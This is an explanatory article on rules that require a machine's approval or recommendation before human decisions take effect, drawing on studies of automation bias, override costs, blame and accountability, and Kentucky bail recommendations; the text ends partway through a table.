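# How rules requiring AI approval affect human deference, dissent and accountability

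## What AI approval rules are and how they can change a decision

An AI approval rule requires a person to get a machine's approval or recommendation before a decision takes effect, or to justify any departure from it. Organisations and governments set these rules, and versions exist in courts, job centres, hospitals, immigration agencies and private companies. The machine is often simpler than the term "AI" suggests. In much of the best-documented research, it is a scoring formula with a few dozen inputs or a program that applies fixed rules, rather than a modern language model. Simple and advanced systems raise the same questions: whether people under such a rule accept answers they would otherwise reject, whether decisions get better or worse, and who is accountable for them.

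### One file, five rules

For example, a caseworker in a child protection office has visited a family twice and thinks the file can close. The office's software uses the family's records to rate the risk of harm as fairly high, and displays "keep open". If the office has no rule about the software, the caseworker closes the file. Five rules would each change that in a different way.

1. The machine must approve. The file cannot close while the software's answer is "keep open". The caseworker can enter more information and hope the answer changes, but has no other way round it.
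2. Staff must consult the machine. The caseworker has to open the assessment before closing the file. Having looked, the caseworker may ignore it.
3. The machine's answer is the default, and a supervisor must approve any override. The file stays open unless the caseworker persuades a superior to let it close.
4. Rejecting the machine's answer requires written reasons. The caseworker can close the file alone, but must first put on record why the software is wrong about this family.
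5. Management scores staff on how closely they match the machine. Nothing stops the closure today. At the end of the quarter, though, it counts against the caseworker. A goal of this kind, that decisions stay within a set distance of the machine's prediction, is a conformity target.

The effect of a rule depends on how managers apply it as well as on its wording. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a simple scoring tool that sorted unemployed people into three profiles from 24 data points, and the profile determined what help a person could apply for. Clerks could accept or refuse the result, so the formal rule was little more than a duty to consult the tool. According to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks overrode it in just under 1 case in 100. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection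 authority for EU institutions, gives part of the reason. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Where they prohibited overrides, the tool's result was final, even though the official procedure let clerks refuse it.

Hospitals have faced the same choice for years with rule-based software. Ordering systems can show a "soft stop", an alert that the clinician usually need only acknowledge, or a "hard stop", which blocks a dangerous order. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, notes that some hard stops lift only after the clinician has taken a significant step, such as calling a pharmacist or a specialist. When alerts are easy to pass, people often override them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between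 49 and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which they had good reason to think irrelevant. The same review describes an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays to treatment. So a machine's warning alone does not ensure that people obey it, and making the warning harder to pass can also cause harm.

### What the machine supplies and what the person does with it

A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, such as a risk score. A recommendation is a statement of what should be done. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail judges in Kentucky, Albright (2025) stresses this difference because a recommendation contains a policy choice that a prediction cannot supply. One office might close a case with a 30% risk of harm while another keeps it open, depending on how each weighs a missed danger against months of needless supervision.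 Albright places decision systems on a spectrum of four settings: people get nothing from an algorithm, they get predictions, they get recommendations as well, or the algorithm's rules dictate the outcome. This spectrum sorts systems mainly by what the algorithm supplies. An organisation also has to choose what disagreement requires, which is how the five rules above differ.

A default is the outcome that takes effect unless someone acts to change it. An override is a human decision that goes against the machine's recommendation. Dissent is any open disagreement with the machine's recommendation, whether through an override, a recorded objection, or an appeal to a superior. A caseworker who follows the software's recommendation to keep a file open, but notes in the file that the recommendation is wrong, has dissented without overriding it.

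Deference means adopting the machine's answer because the machine gave it, rather than because one's own review supports it. The agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the machine's recommendation, cannot establish deference because two competent judges of the same file will often agree. A file can also stay open under a "machine must approve" rule without deference, if the caseworker argued for closing it and was overruled. The caseworker starts to defer when they stop proposing closures that the software is likely to reject.

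Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice while neglecting other evidence. People show it when they act on wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Over-reliance is accepting the machine's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Telling these two apart requires knowing the right answer, which is the main difficulty in measuring reliance and automation bias.

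### When the human signs last

An AI approval rule lets a machine veto a person's decision. Public debate mostly concerns the reverse arrangement, in which the machine decides and a human must approve. Several laws require this human veto as a safeguard.

In practice they often have the same effect. For example, a caseworker may have to confirm the software's proposal to "keep open", but refusing requires a written justification and a conversation with a supervisor. This combines the third and fourth rules, except that the human signs last instead of first. Tony Bader, a technology executive writing in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), argues that when AI has already ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default, much of the decision has been made before anyone clicks "approve". He writes that if managers must defend every departure from the AI's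 recommendation, "human oversight becomes ceremonial." The piece is opinion and offers no data on this point, but the EDPS reaches a similar view from cases. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a human formally makes while following the system, and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

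One of the EDPS's cases is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and used data-matching software, not modern AI, to compare tax records with welfare claims and generate debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Employees were not required to agree with the software's results, but stopping to question a notice made those targets harder to meet.

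### Four routes from a rule to deference

The simplest reason to go along with a machine is that its answer carries information. If the software has learned from a hundred thousand families and the caseworker from three hundred, a sensible caseworker who sees "keep open" should become less sure about closing. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that a person should treat the machine's output as one reason among their others, usually a weighty one. The stronger view, which Lange rejects, is that the verdict of a reliably better source should replace the person's own reasons, since mixing those in will on average make the person less accurate. On Lange's account, the person should hold back from deferring when the case falls outside what the system has been validated for, when the system shows recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the person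 knows something the system probably did not take into account. The caseworker may well have learned something of that last kind on the two visits.

An AI veto can improve results when it blocks only the human decisions likely to do badly. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets most prices and category managers can override it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments that in effect gave a machine a veto over those managers. In the first, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, the company blocked the managers' price changes that were predicted to do badly, and profits rose. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked managers' changes regardless of their predicted quality. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly. There was evidence that the changes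 predicted to do well had been raising profits, which suggests that the blanket veto discarded managers' useful knowledge of fashion along with their mistakes. Both experiments measured the effects of changing which prices were applied, so they don't show whether managers would propose different prices under a permanent veto.

Disagreeing also takes more time and effort than agreeing. A reviewer can agree with one click, but an override may require a form, a phone call and a wait for the supervisor, on a day with forty other files. AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time to consider decisions in detail as the main reason for the tiny override rate in the Polish job centres.

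Blame can also change the decision. If the caseworker closes the file against the software's advice and a child is hurt, that advice will be the first thing an inquiry finds. If the caseworker follows the advice and things go wrong, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the tool. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a small model of this that separates the effect of blame from the effect of information.

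In the model a person chooses between a safe action (here, keeping the file open) and a risky one (closing it). Needlessly playing safe costs *c*₁. Taking the risk when things turn out badly costs *c*₂. A person who cares only about these costs should take the risk whenever the probability of a bad outcome is at or below

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Put *c*₁ at 1 and *c*₂ at 4, and the caseworker should close any file with a risk of 20% or less. Now add a personal penalty *d* for taking the risk against the machine's advice and being wrong. When the machine recommends the safe action, the threshold becomes

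*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*).

With *d* at 5, it drops to 10%. A caseworker who puts the risk at 15% after weighing everything, including the software's answer, would close the file in the first situation but keep it open in the second. Information changes the caseworker's estimate of the risk, while blame changes how much risk they will accept. The penalty can also work in the other direction. If the software recommends closing, and needlessly keeping the file open against its advice carries an extra penalty of 1, the caseworker will close files with a risk of up to 33%. In the model, this extra adherence makes decisions worse because the caseworker's private knowledge no longer affects the outcome.

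Effort can produce the same behaviour as fear of blame. McLaughlin and Spiess attach their penalty to mistakes, whereas paperwork falls on every override, right or wrong. If the paperwork in the example adds a flat loss of 0.5 to each override, with no blame at all, the threshold again falls from 20% to 10%. Someone who saw only the decisions could not tell whether a caseworker was overworked or frightened, but a shorter form would help in the first case and do little in the second.

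The last route is slower. People who expect the machine's answer to prevail may stop forming their own view and, after enough years, lose the ability to form one. Lange calls this expertise atrophy, and Bader asks where experienced decision-makers will come from if junior staff never do the work that develops judgement. Nobody in this position feels overruled, so the effect is hard to see from inside an organisation. This is the route for which these sources offer more argument than measurement.

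Professional tennis separates the four routes better than most real cases do. From 2006 players could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, publicly overturn it. Officials made their calls without seeing the machine's assessment, so it could not inform them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) found that their calls still shifted. Among balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher under review, while among balls just inside it the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. Officials seem to have favoured the mistake that was less unpleasant to have exposed, since an overturned "out" call can force the umpire to make another disputable ruling, on whether to replay the point. The study found no sign that officials grew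 careless because a machine would catch their errors. This counts somewhat against the fourth route, at least where people must decide before the machine's answer appears. However, tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and officials might have reacted the same way to human reviewers.

Kentucky judges already had risk scores when the state added recommendations, and Albright found that the recommendations changed bail decisions even though the calculation of the scores had not changed. The causes are much harder to separate in Poland, where clerks lacked time and also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their day-to-day work, so belief in the tool's accuracy is very unlikely to be the only reason clerks deferred to it. In *How Context Matters*, a study of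 the same system, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) concludes that policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology itself all shaped how far staff could oversee it, and criticises earlier research for focusing too much on the limits of human cognition.

None of these routes always changes the decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases, and several studies in which officials often overrode recommendations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff at an American child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

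### Three ways of being accountable

People use "accountable" for at least three different things, and an approval rule can push them in different directions.

Answering for an outcome means taking the blame or credit for what happened. The blame route depends on this sense. Albright writes of recommendations reducing a judge's "liability", but in that account they mostly shift blame. The EDPS warns organisations against adding a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. When a rule requires the machine's approval, a caseworker can also deflect blame onto the machine by saying, truthfully, that the file would not close without it.

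Legal liability is the narrower question of whether a court or regulator can make someone pay compensation or face a penalty. It doesn't always match blame. For example, a doctor who follows a machine's recommendation may escape criticism from colleagues but still lose a malpractice case.

To answer for how a decision was reached, a person must be able to give the actual reasons so that someone else can check them. Mandatory software can undermine this even when nobody disputes the outcome. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes eCAT, a program that American disability examiners must use when they first assess a claim. It leads the examiner through a fixed series of screens, without making any prediction, and produces a standard document that becomes the agency's official explanation, which judges read on appeal. In one update, the agency configured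 eCAT so that examiners could no longer use a particular rule to direct a determination, but it did not amend the regulation that contains the rule. Talbert worries about lines of reasoning that the law allows but the screens do not offer. These never enter the document, so a judge cannot tell whether the examiner considered such an argument and dropped it or never had the chance to make it.

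## How studies measure deference to automated advice

In the standard experiment, a participant judges a case alone and records an answer. The participant then sees a machine's advice, which the experimenters have made wrong in some cases, and records a final answer. The experimenters know the right answer to every case, so they can distinguish agreement with correct advice from agreement with wrong advice. They compare the participant's two answers to check whether the advice changed the first one.

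Besides the agreement rate, researchers use three measures to summarise the results. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements with the machine after which the person adopted its answer. The over-reliance rate is the share of the machine's wrong answers that people accepted, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that they rejected.

### Two offices with 97% agreement

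Take an invented office where reviewers decide 200 yes-or-no cases with help from an AI that is right in 170 of them.

| | AI right (170 cases) | AI wrong (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept its answer | 168 | 26 |
| Reviewers reject its answer | 2 | 4 |

The reviewers agree with the AI in 194 cases, or 97%. They accept 26 of its 30 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 87%, and reject 2 of its 170 right answers, an under-reliance rate of about 1%. Because there are only two possible answers, a reviewer who rejects a wrong one gives the right one. The reviewers are therefore right in 168 plus 4 cases, or 86%, compared with 85% for the AI alone. They correct four of the AI's mistakes and add two of their own.

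In a second hypothetical office, the AI is right in 194 of 200 cases. Careful reviewers catch all six errors and accept everything else, so they also agree with the AI 97% of the time, but their final accuracy is 100%. An inspector could not distinguish the two offices by their agreement rates alone.

The answers reviewers give before seeing the advice also matter. Suppose the reviewers in the first office, judging alone, had been right in 160 cases, including 140 that the AI also got right and 20 that it got wrong. They would at first have disagreed with the AI in 50 cases. To reach the totals in the table, they must have switched to the AI's answer in 44 of these, a switching rate of 88%. In 28 cases the switch corrected a mistake, and in 16 it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so the advice raised overall accuracy from 80% to 86%. In 10 of the 26 cases where reviewers accepted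 a wrong answer, they had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. An over-reliance rate calculated without first answers counts those 10 cases as if the AI had caused them.

Even a reviewer who switches to the machine's answer may not be deferring in the strict sense. The advice may have prompted them to recheck the file and find something they had missed. Or they may still believe their first answer and have switched because disagreeing would have had worse consequences for them, a possibility central to McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Experimenters can narrow this down by giving people better evidence than the machine's advice and seeing whether they use it. Asking for a first answer can also change how people treat the advice, so some experiments compare people who have the machine with a separate group who work without it.

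Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect automation bias to be hard to prove outside the laboratory, in real oversight systems, because the true outcome of many decisions will be difficult or impossible to identify. For example, if a caseworker keeps a file open on the software's advice, nobody learns whether closing it would have been safe.

### The flight simulator

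Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, press a button at each waypoint on a map, and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. The waypoints and gauges produced 100 events. Half the students also had the monitoring aid, a scripted program that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the other instruments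 were always accurate.

When the aid gave no prompt, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one.

Overconfidence in the aid does not easily explain this. The students guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it over instruments they knew to be perfect.

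The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, and those without it to 83.68. The paper's abstract stresses that people without the aid performed better, which was true for the events that the aid mishandled. The aid gained students about 11 correct responses among the 88 events where it worked and lost them about six among the 12 where it failed. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how bad the failures are, and a count of correct responses treats every event as equally important.

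These were students, but professionals make the same kind of mistake. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which researchers set up an AI assistant to give radiologists wrong assessments of some mammograms. When the assessment was wrong, accuracy fell from around 80% to about 22% among inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists, and from nearly 80% to 45% among very experienced ones, so experience gave a little protection.

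### Accountable to whom, and for what

If people follow a machine partly because nobody will ask them why, then making them answer for their decisions should reduce their errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Making students accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Both kinds of accountability give people a reason to check whether the machine is right. A manager who holds staff to a conformity target instead makes them accountable for matching the machine, and this result gives no reason to expect that they will check more.

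A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters had made accountable.

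Professional pilots responded less to being held accountable. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots who already flew highly automated aircraft and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this finding came only from a later analysis of the same data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. An organisation can impose a reporting duty, but it is much less clear that it can make people feel accountable.

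The benefits of accountability also depend on whether people know their audience. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis (Wilkins, 2019), cites a review of research on accountability between people. The review found that the benefits were usually greatest when people learned before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and when they did not know the audience. Wilkins points out that in real workplaces people usually do know the audience, for instance a manager. Under an AI approval rule, staff also know which answer they will have to explain, because the manager has already announced it, so they can satisfy the manager by agreeing with the machine without thinking harder.

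Two recent experiments show that reliance on automated advice depends heavily on what the audience wants. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to categorise images with AI recommendations. The workers hoped for a contract extension, which depended on feedback from a human resources evaluator. When the evaluator could see how far they relied on the AI, they relied on it too little, adopting its recommendations less often and performing measurably worse. They seem to have worried that relying on the AI would make them look bad.

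Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the Frankfurt School and the business school ESMT Berlin, studied how managers judge people who receive automated advice. Their laboratory experiment, announced in January 2025, is described in a press release, ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*. Decision-makers chose whether to follow a model's recommendation, and managers then set their bonuses. Managers paid less to people who departed from the recommendation, even when the departure led to a better result. Decision-makers responded by following recommendations against their own better judgement, and decisions got worse. Gaskell, in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, adds that the penalty was especially likely when a decision ended badly. The press release gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the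 penalty, so it supports little beyond the direction of the effect.

The result still adds to the account of blame, because a manager who cuts the bonus even for correct overrides penalizes disagreement itself, as the paperwork did in the caseworker example.

These two experiments found opposite effects, but both results make sense if people try to show evaluators what they think those evaluators value. Almog's workers expected the evaluator to value independence, while the managers in the ESMT experiment valued adherence. An approval rule makes adherence the expected behaviour, so embarrassment about relying on AI probably has little effect in offices that have one.

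How an organisation describes an AI system can also affect who feels answerable for its errors. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group gave 1,261 managers identical documents containing errors, attributing each document to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that managers reviewed work less carefully once they thought of the AI as a colleague. Among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those shown the "AI employee" label caught 16% fewer errors than those shown the "AI tool" label. They also placed more of the accountability on the AI and asked for additional review by someone else 44% more often. The label made little difference among the other managers.

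### Making disagreement cost more work

Several of the rules in the caseworker example let people reject the machine's advice but make them do extra work first. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied whether rejection required extra work, using 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw tables from company reports and a greenhouse gas figure labeled as coming from an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures by hand, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables. To reject a figure, half the participants only had to mark it incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right value.

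Participants who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures, which increased over-reliance, and rejected fewer right ones, which reduced under-reliance. These changes roughly cancelled out, with raw accuracy at 68% with the extra work and 66% without it. The researchers found no difference in accuracy after adjusting for participants' characteristics and the time they took. A little extra work to disagree therefore reduced both good and bad objections. A manager who saw only the fall in rejections might conclude that staff had become more deferential, or that they had stopped making frivolous objections, and either conclusion would be partly right.

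Other parts of the experiment had less effect than the researchers expected. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more suspicious afterwards than those who saw three right ones, and a bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among people who had answered a survey a week earlier, those sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. But the researchers could not assign scepticism at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways that make them better at the task.

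The type of error mattered most. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Many who missed these errors would probably have made the same mistake without AI, like the reviewers in the 10 cases above. They lacked knowledge more than vigilance. This may be a problem for approval rules as AI improves, because if better systems make fewer careless slips, a larger share of the remaining errors will be the kind that reviewers are worst at catching.

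The experiment comes close to testing an approval rule, but disagreeing was very easy. Entering a number takes seconds, and the participant's rejection always stood, with no supervisor who could refuse it.

### Making people use the machine

An organisation can also order its staff to use a machine. In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Xinyu Cao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and three colleagues report a field experiment on such an order at a large online education company in China. The company used an algorithm to match prospective students with teachers for a trial class. Charts in the paper's appendix date the experiment to 2019, so the algorithm predates the current generation of AI.

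CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* describes a company whose sales staff had been avoiding a sales algorithm. They used it for only 20% of prospective students on average, and tended to choose those least likely to buy, which made the algorithm look worse than it was. The company divided 171 sales staff into three groups for three weeks: one had to use the algorithm, one could not use it, and one could choose. The algorithm converted prospects into customers about as well as the staff did, with much less manual work.

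In the month after the order ended, staff who had been under it used the algorithm 15.8 percentage points more. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* adds that the effect held whatever people's earlier level of use and did not fade over time. The researchers favour learning over habit as the explanation. If habit were the cause, individual results should have mattered little, but staff whose sales had improved most under the order tended to use the algorithm most afterwards, and to use it more for their best prospects.

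This is good evidence that forcing people to use a machine can correct an unfair belief about it, but weaker evidence about deference. The experiment measured how often people used the algorithm without separating its good matches from its bad ones, so it gives no over-reliance rate. Since the tool performed about as well as the staff and saved them work, using it more was a sensible response to experience. If people used it more because they had learned how well it worked, three weeks with a poor tool should lead them to use it less. Learning also needs feedback, and sales staff could soon see who bought a course. A caseworker who keeps a file open because the software requires it gets no such feedback, so years of compulsory use might teach them nothing about whether the software is right.

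Some evidence also supports the opposite approach, letting people overrule the machine early. University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) describes an online experiment with 161 participants. Those who could overrule AI decisions from early on became more motivated and better able to understand complex tasks, especially when their pay depended on performance. The two findings are compatible, because the sales staff learned about the tool while the Auckland participants learned about the task. Staff need to learn both to know when the machine is wrong. The Auckland result also gives some support to the worry about lost expertise, although a short online task cannot show how someone's judgement changes over a career.

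### What the experiments leave out

Most participants in these studies have little at stake. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 experiments on AI-assisted decisions that used crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. They warn that pay, rather than the seriousness of the simulated decision, can become these workers' main motive. In 41 of the papers, the researchers mentioned only a basic payment, with no bonus for correct answers. A participant who wrongly "releases" an imaginary defendant loses nothing, whereas a judge who wrongly releases a real one may be named in the newspapers. Fear of blame, which would encourage deference, could therefore be much stronger at work than in an experiment. Professional pride, which would discourage deference, could be stronger too.

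Participants also rarely face a backlog. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* describes a study in which hotel managers struggled to adjust an algorithm's recommended room prices because there were so many. A high agreement rate in those hotels would partly reflect how many prices managers had to review in a working day. An experiment that gives people ten tables and unlimited time cannot reproduce that pressure.

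Errors are usually far more common in experiments than in a system that an organisation would keep. In the part of Beck and colleagues' task that counted towards the results, four of the seven figures were wrong. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model of why the error rate matters, in which a better AI gives a reviewer more incentive to let it decide. In the first of the invented offices above, a reviewer who checks every case finds an error in about one case in seven, while in the second the same effort finds one in 33. People who stay alert in an experiment where the machine is often wrong may therefore stop checking a system that rarely is.

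The largest omission from these experiments is the influence of superiors. The ESMT experiment included managers who could cut a bonus, but managers in an experiment cannot block a promotion or remember an awkward override for years. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, since most experiments are short.

None of these experiments randomly assigns people to a rule that a machine must approve their decisions, then measures whether they change what they propose. Beck and colleagues randomised how much work it took to reject a suggestion, and the Chinese company randomised whether use was compulsory. The Zalando pricing trials came closest to a real veto, but did not track what managers proposed. A direct test would give some reviewers advice they could freely ignore, require others to justify rejecting it, and give the machine a veto over the rest.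 It would plant errors at a realistic rate and record what each person wanted to do before the machine could block it.

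## Bail decisions in the United States: what a recommendation adds to a risk score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the person can leave jail before trial. The judge may release the person without payment or set money bail, a sum the person must post to get out. The legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will protect the public and bring the person back to court. Someone who cannot pay stays in jail without a conviction. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

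Many courts give judges deciding bail a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Most of these tools are simple point scores, and none of those described here can overrule a judge. They fall at the mild end of AI approval rules, because a judge must at most review the tool's output and explain any departure from it. Bail is still one of the best settings for studying such rules, because courts record thousands of similar decisions and what the released defendants did next.

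### Kentucky's score and the law of June 2011

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used the same version of its Pretrial Risk Assessment. Staff at the state's pretrial agency fitted a statistical model to past court records and turned the result into a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case is pending adds seven points, far more than any other answer. A past conviction for escape adds three, and not having a verified local address adds two. Totals of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

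A hypothetical defendant with another case pending (7 points), a past misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified local address (2) scores 13, which is moderate risk. Having no verified means of support would add one point and make the case high risk.

A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant, worked out the score, and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call.

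A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 required judges to consider the risk level, which officers could previously leave out of these calls. The law also recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring formula.

Judges could easily depart from the recommendation. According to Albright, they only had to give the officer a reason over the phone, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. This arrangement combined two rules from the caseworker example, a duty to consult the machine and a duty to give reasons for rejecting its answer. Both duties were very light, as judges had no paperwork to complete and no supervisor to persuade. The effort of overriding therefore cannot explain much of what happened next.

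The law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of cases. Before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation designed to match existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature chose scores below 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

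Albright used records of about 131,000 first bail decisions to find out how much of the change in judges' behaviour came from the recommendation itself. Albright counts a decision as "lenient" if it required no money. The analysis excludes offences for which the same law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the mix of those cases would have changed in June 2011 for reasons unrelated to judges.

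Something besides the law might have changed that summer, so Albright used the high-risk cases, which never received a recommendation, as a comparison group. Lenient decisions in low-risk and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, a relative increase of about 50%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. High-risk cases showed no similar rise. Kentucky had changed the scoring formula in March, so only about twelve weeks of data precede the law, which leaves little history to confirm that the groups had been following the same trend.

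The 50% figure also overstates the recommendation's effect, because the law required judges to hear the risk level too. If some judges had previously been deciding without it, part of the increase came from learning the risk level.

Albright narrowed this down by comparing cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants who score 13 and 14 present almost the same risk, but after the law only those who scored 13 came with a recommendation. In that period, cases just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to end in a lenient decision than cases just above it. The recommendation does not explain the whole gap, because judges also saw different risk labels, "moderate" below the line and "high" above it, and about 60% of defendants just above the line had a felony conviction, compared with 40% just below. Both differences existed before the law, when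 the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of lenient decisions in cases that scored 14.

| Extra lenient decisions just below the line (percentage points) | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk (recommendation stops here) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Between low and moderate risk (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

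The lower row of the table corrects for judges who had been deciding without the score. Low-risk and moderate-risk defendants received the same recommendation after the law, and neither group had one before it, so the gap between them reflects the risk level alone. That gap was 9.9 points once judges had to hear the risk level and 7.9 points, or 80% as large, before then. Albright infers that judges had been using the risk level in about 80% of cases.

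In the other 20%, the law gave judges a label they had not been using, and this could account for some of the 6.2 points. Before the law, judges used the labels in 80% of cases, and hearing "moderate" rather than "high" produced a gap of at most 6.5 points. If they had used the labels in every case, the gap would have been at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8). The newly used label therefore accounts for at most a fifth of 8.1, or 1.6 points, which means the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That is a 30 to 40% increase in lenient decisions from the 16% base in these marginal cases.

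The lower end of that range depends on the 80% estimate, which comes from a two-point difference that was not statistically significant. The calculation also assumes that judges used the score equally often at both lines. If they had used it in only half of cases before the law, the recommendation's effect could be as low as zero under the same calculation.

For this reason, Albright's separate test on obviously low-risk defendants is especially useful. These defendants, who made up 7% of the data, faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of 0, meaning they had no past convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. A judge who hears those facts can tell that the risk is low without a label, so the score adds almost nothing. Lenient decisions in these cases still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points from a base of 66%, a relative increase of 22%, which better prediction is unlikely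 to explain.

The tests give good evidence that judges responded to something other than the score, but less evidence of why. The recommendation was in a statute, and the checklist only determined which defendants it covered. Some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature's wishes, and the same advice from a software company might have moved them less. Albright cites a finding by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that makes respect for lawmakers alone less likely as a general explanation. They studied sentencing guidelines, which also use a worksheet to produce a recommended outcome, and found that miscalculated recommendations still affected sentences, even though the legislature had not intended those recommendations.

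### How blame moves the line between release and detention

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the damage a bad release could do to a judge's reputation. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a detained person would have caused no trouble, so a judge who worries about reputation has a reason to be strict. Once the law was in place, a judge whose decision turned out badly could point to the legislature's recommendation. McKay quotes Albright making the same point about where the blame may go.

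As with the caseworker, this can change decisions without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge faces a penalty of 1 for detaining someone and 5 for a release that goes wrong. The expected penalty for release is the risk multiplied by 5, so release is the better choice for the judge when the risk is below 20%. A recommendation to release spreads some of the blame and reduces the penalty for a bad outcome to 4. A recommendation to detain makes the same release look reckless and raises the penalty to 8.

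| What the judge is told to do | Cost of detention | Cost of a release that goes wrong | Judge releases when risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Release | 1 | 4 | 25% |
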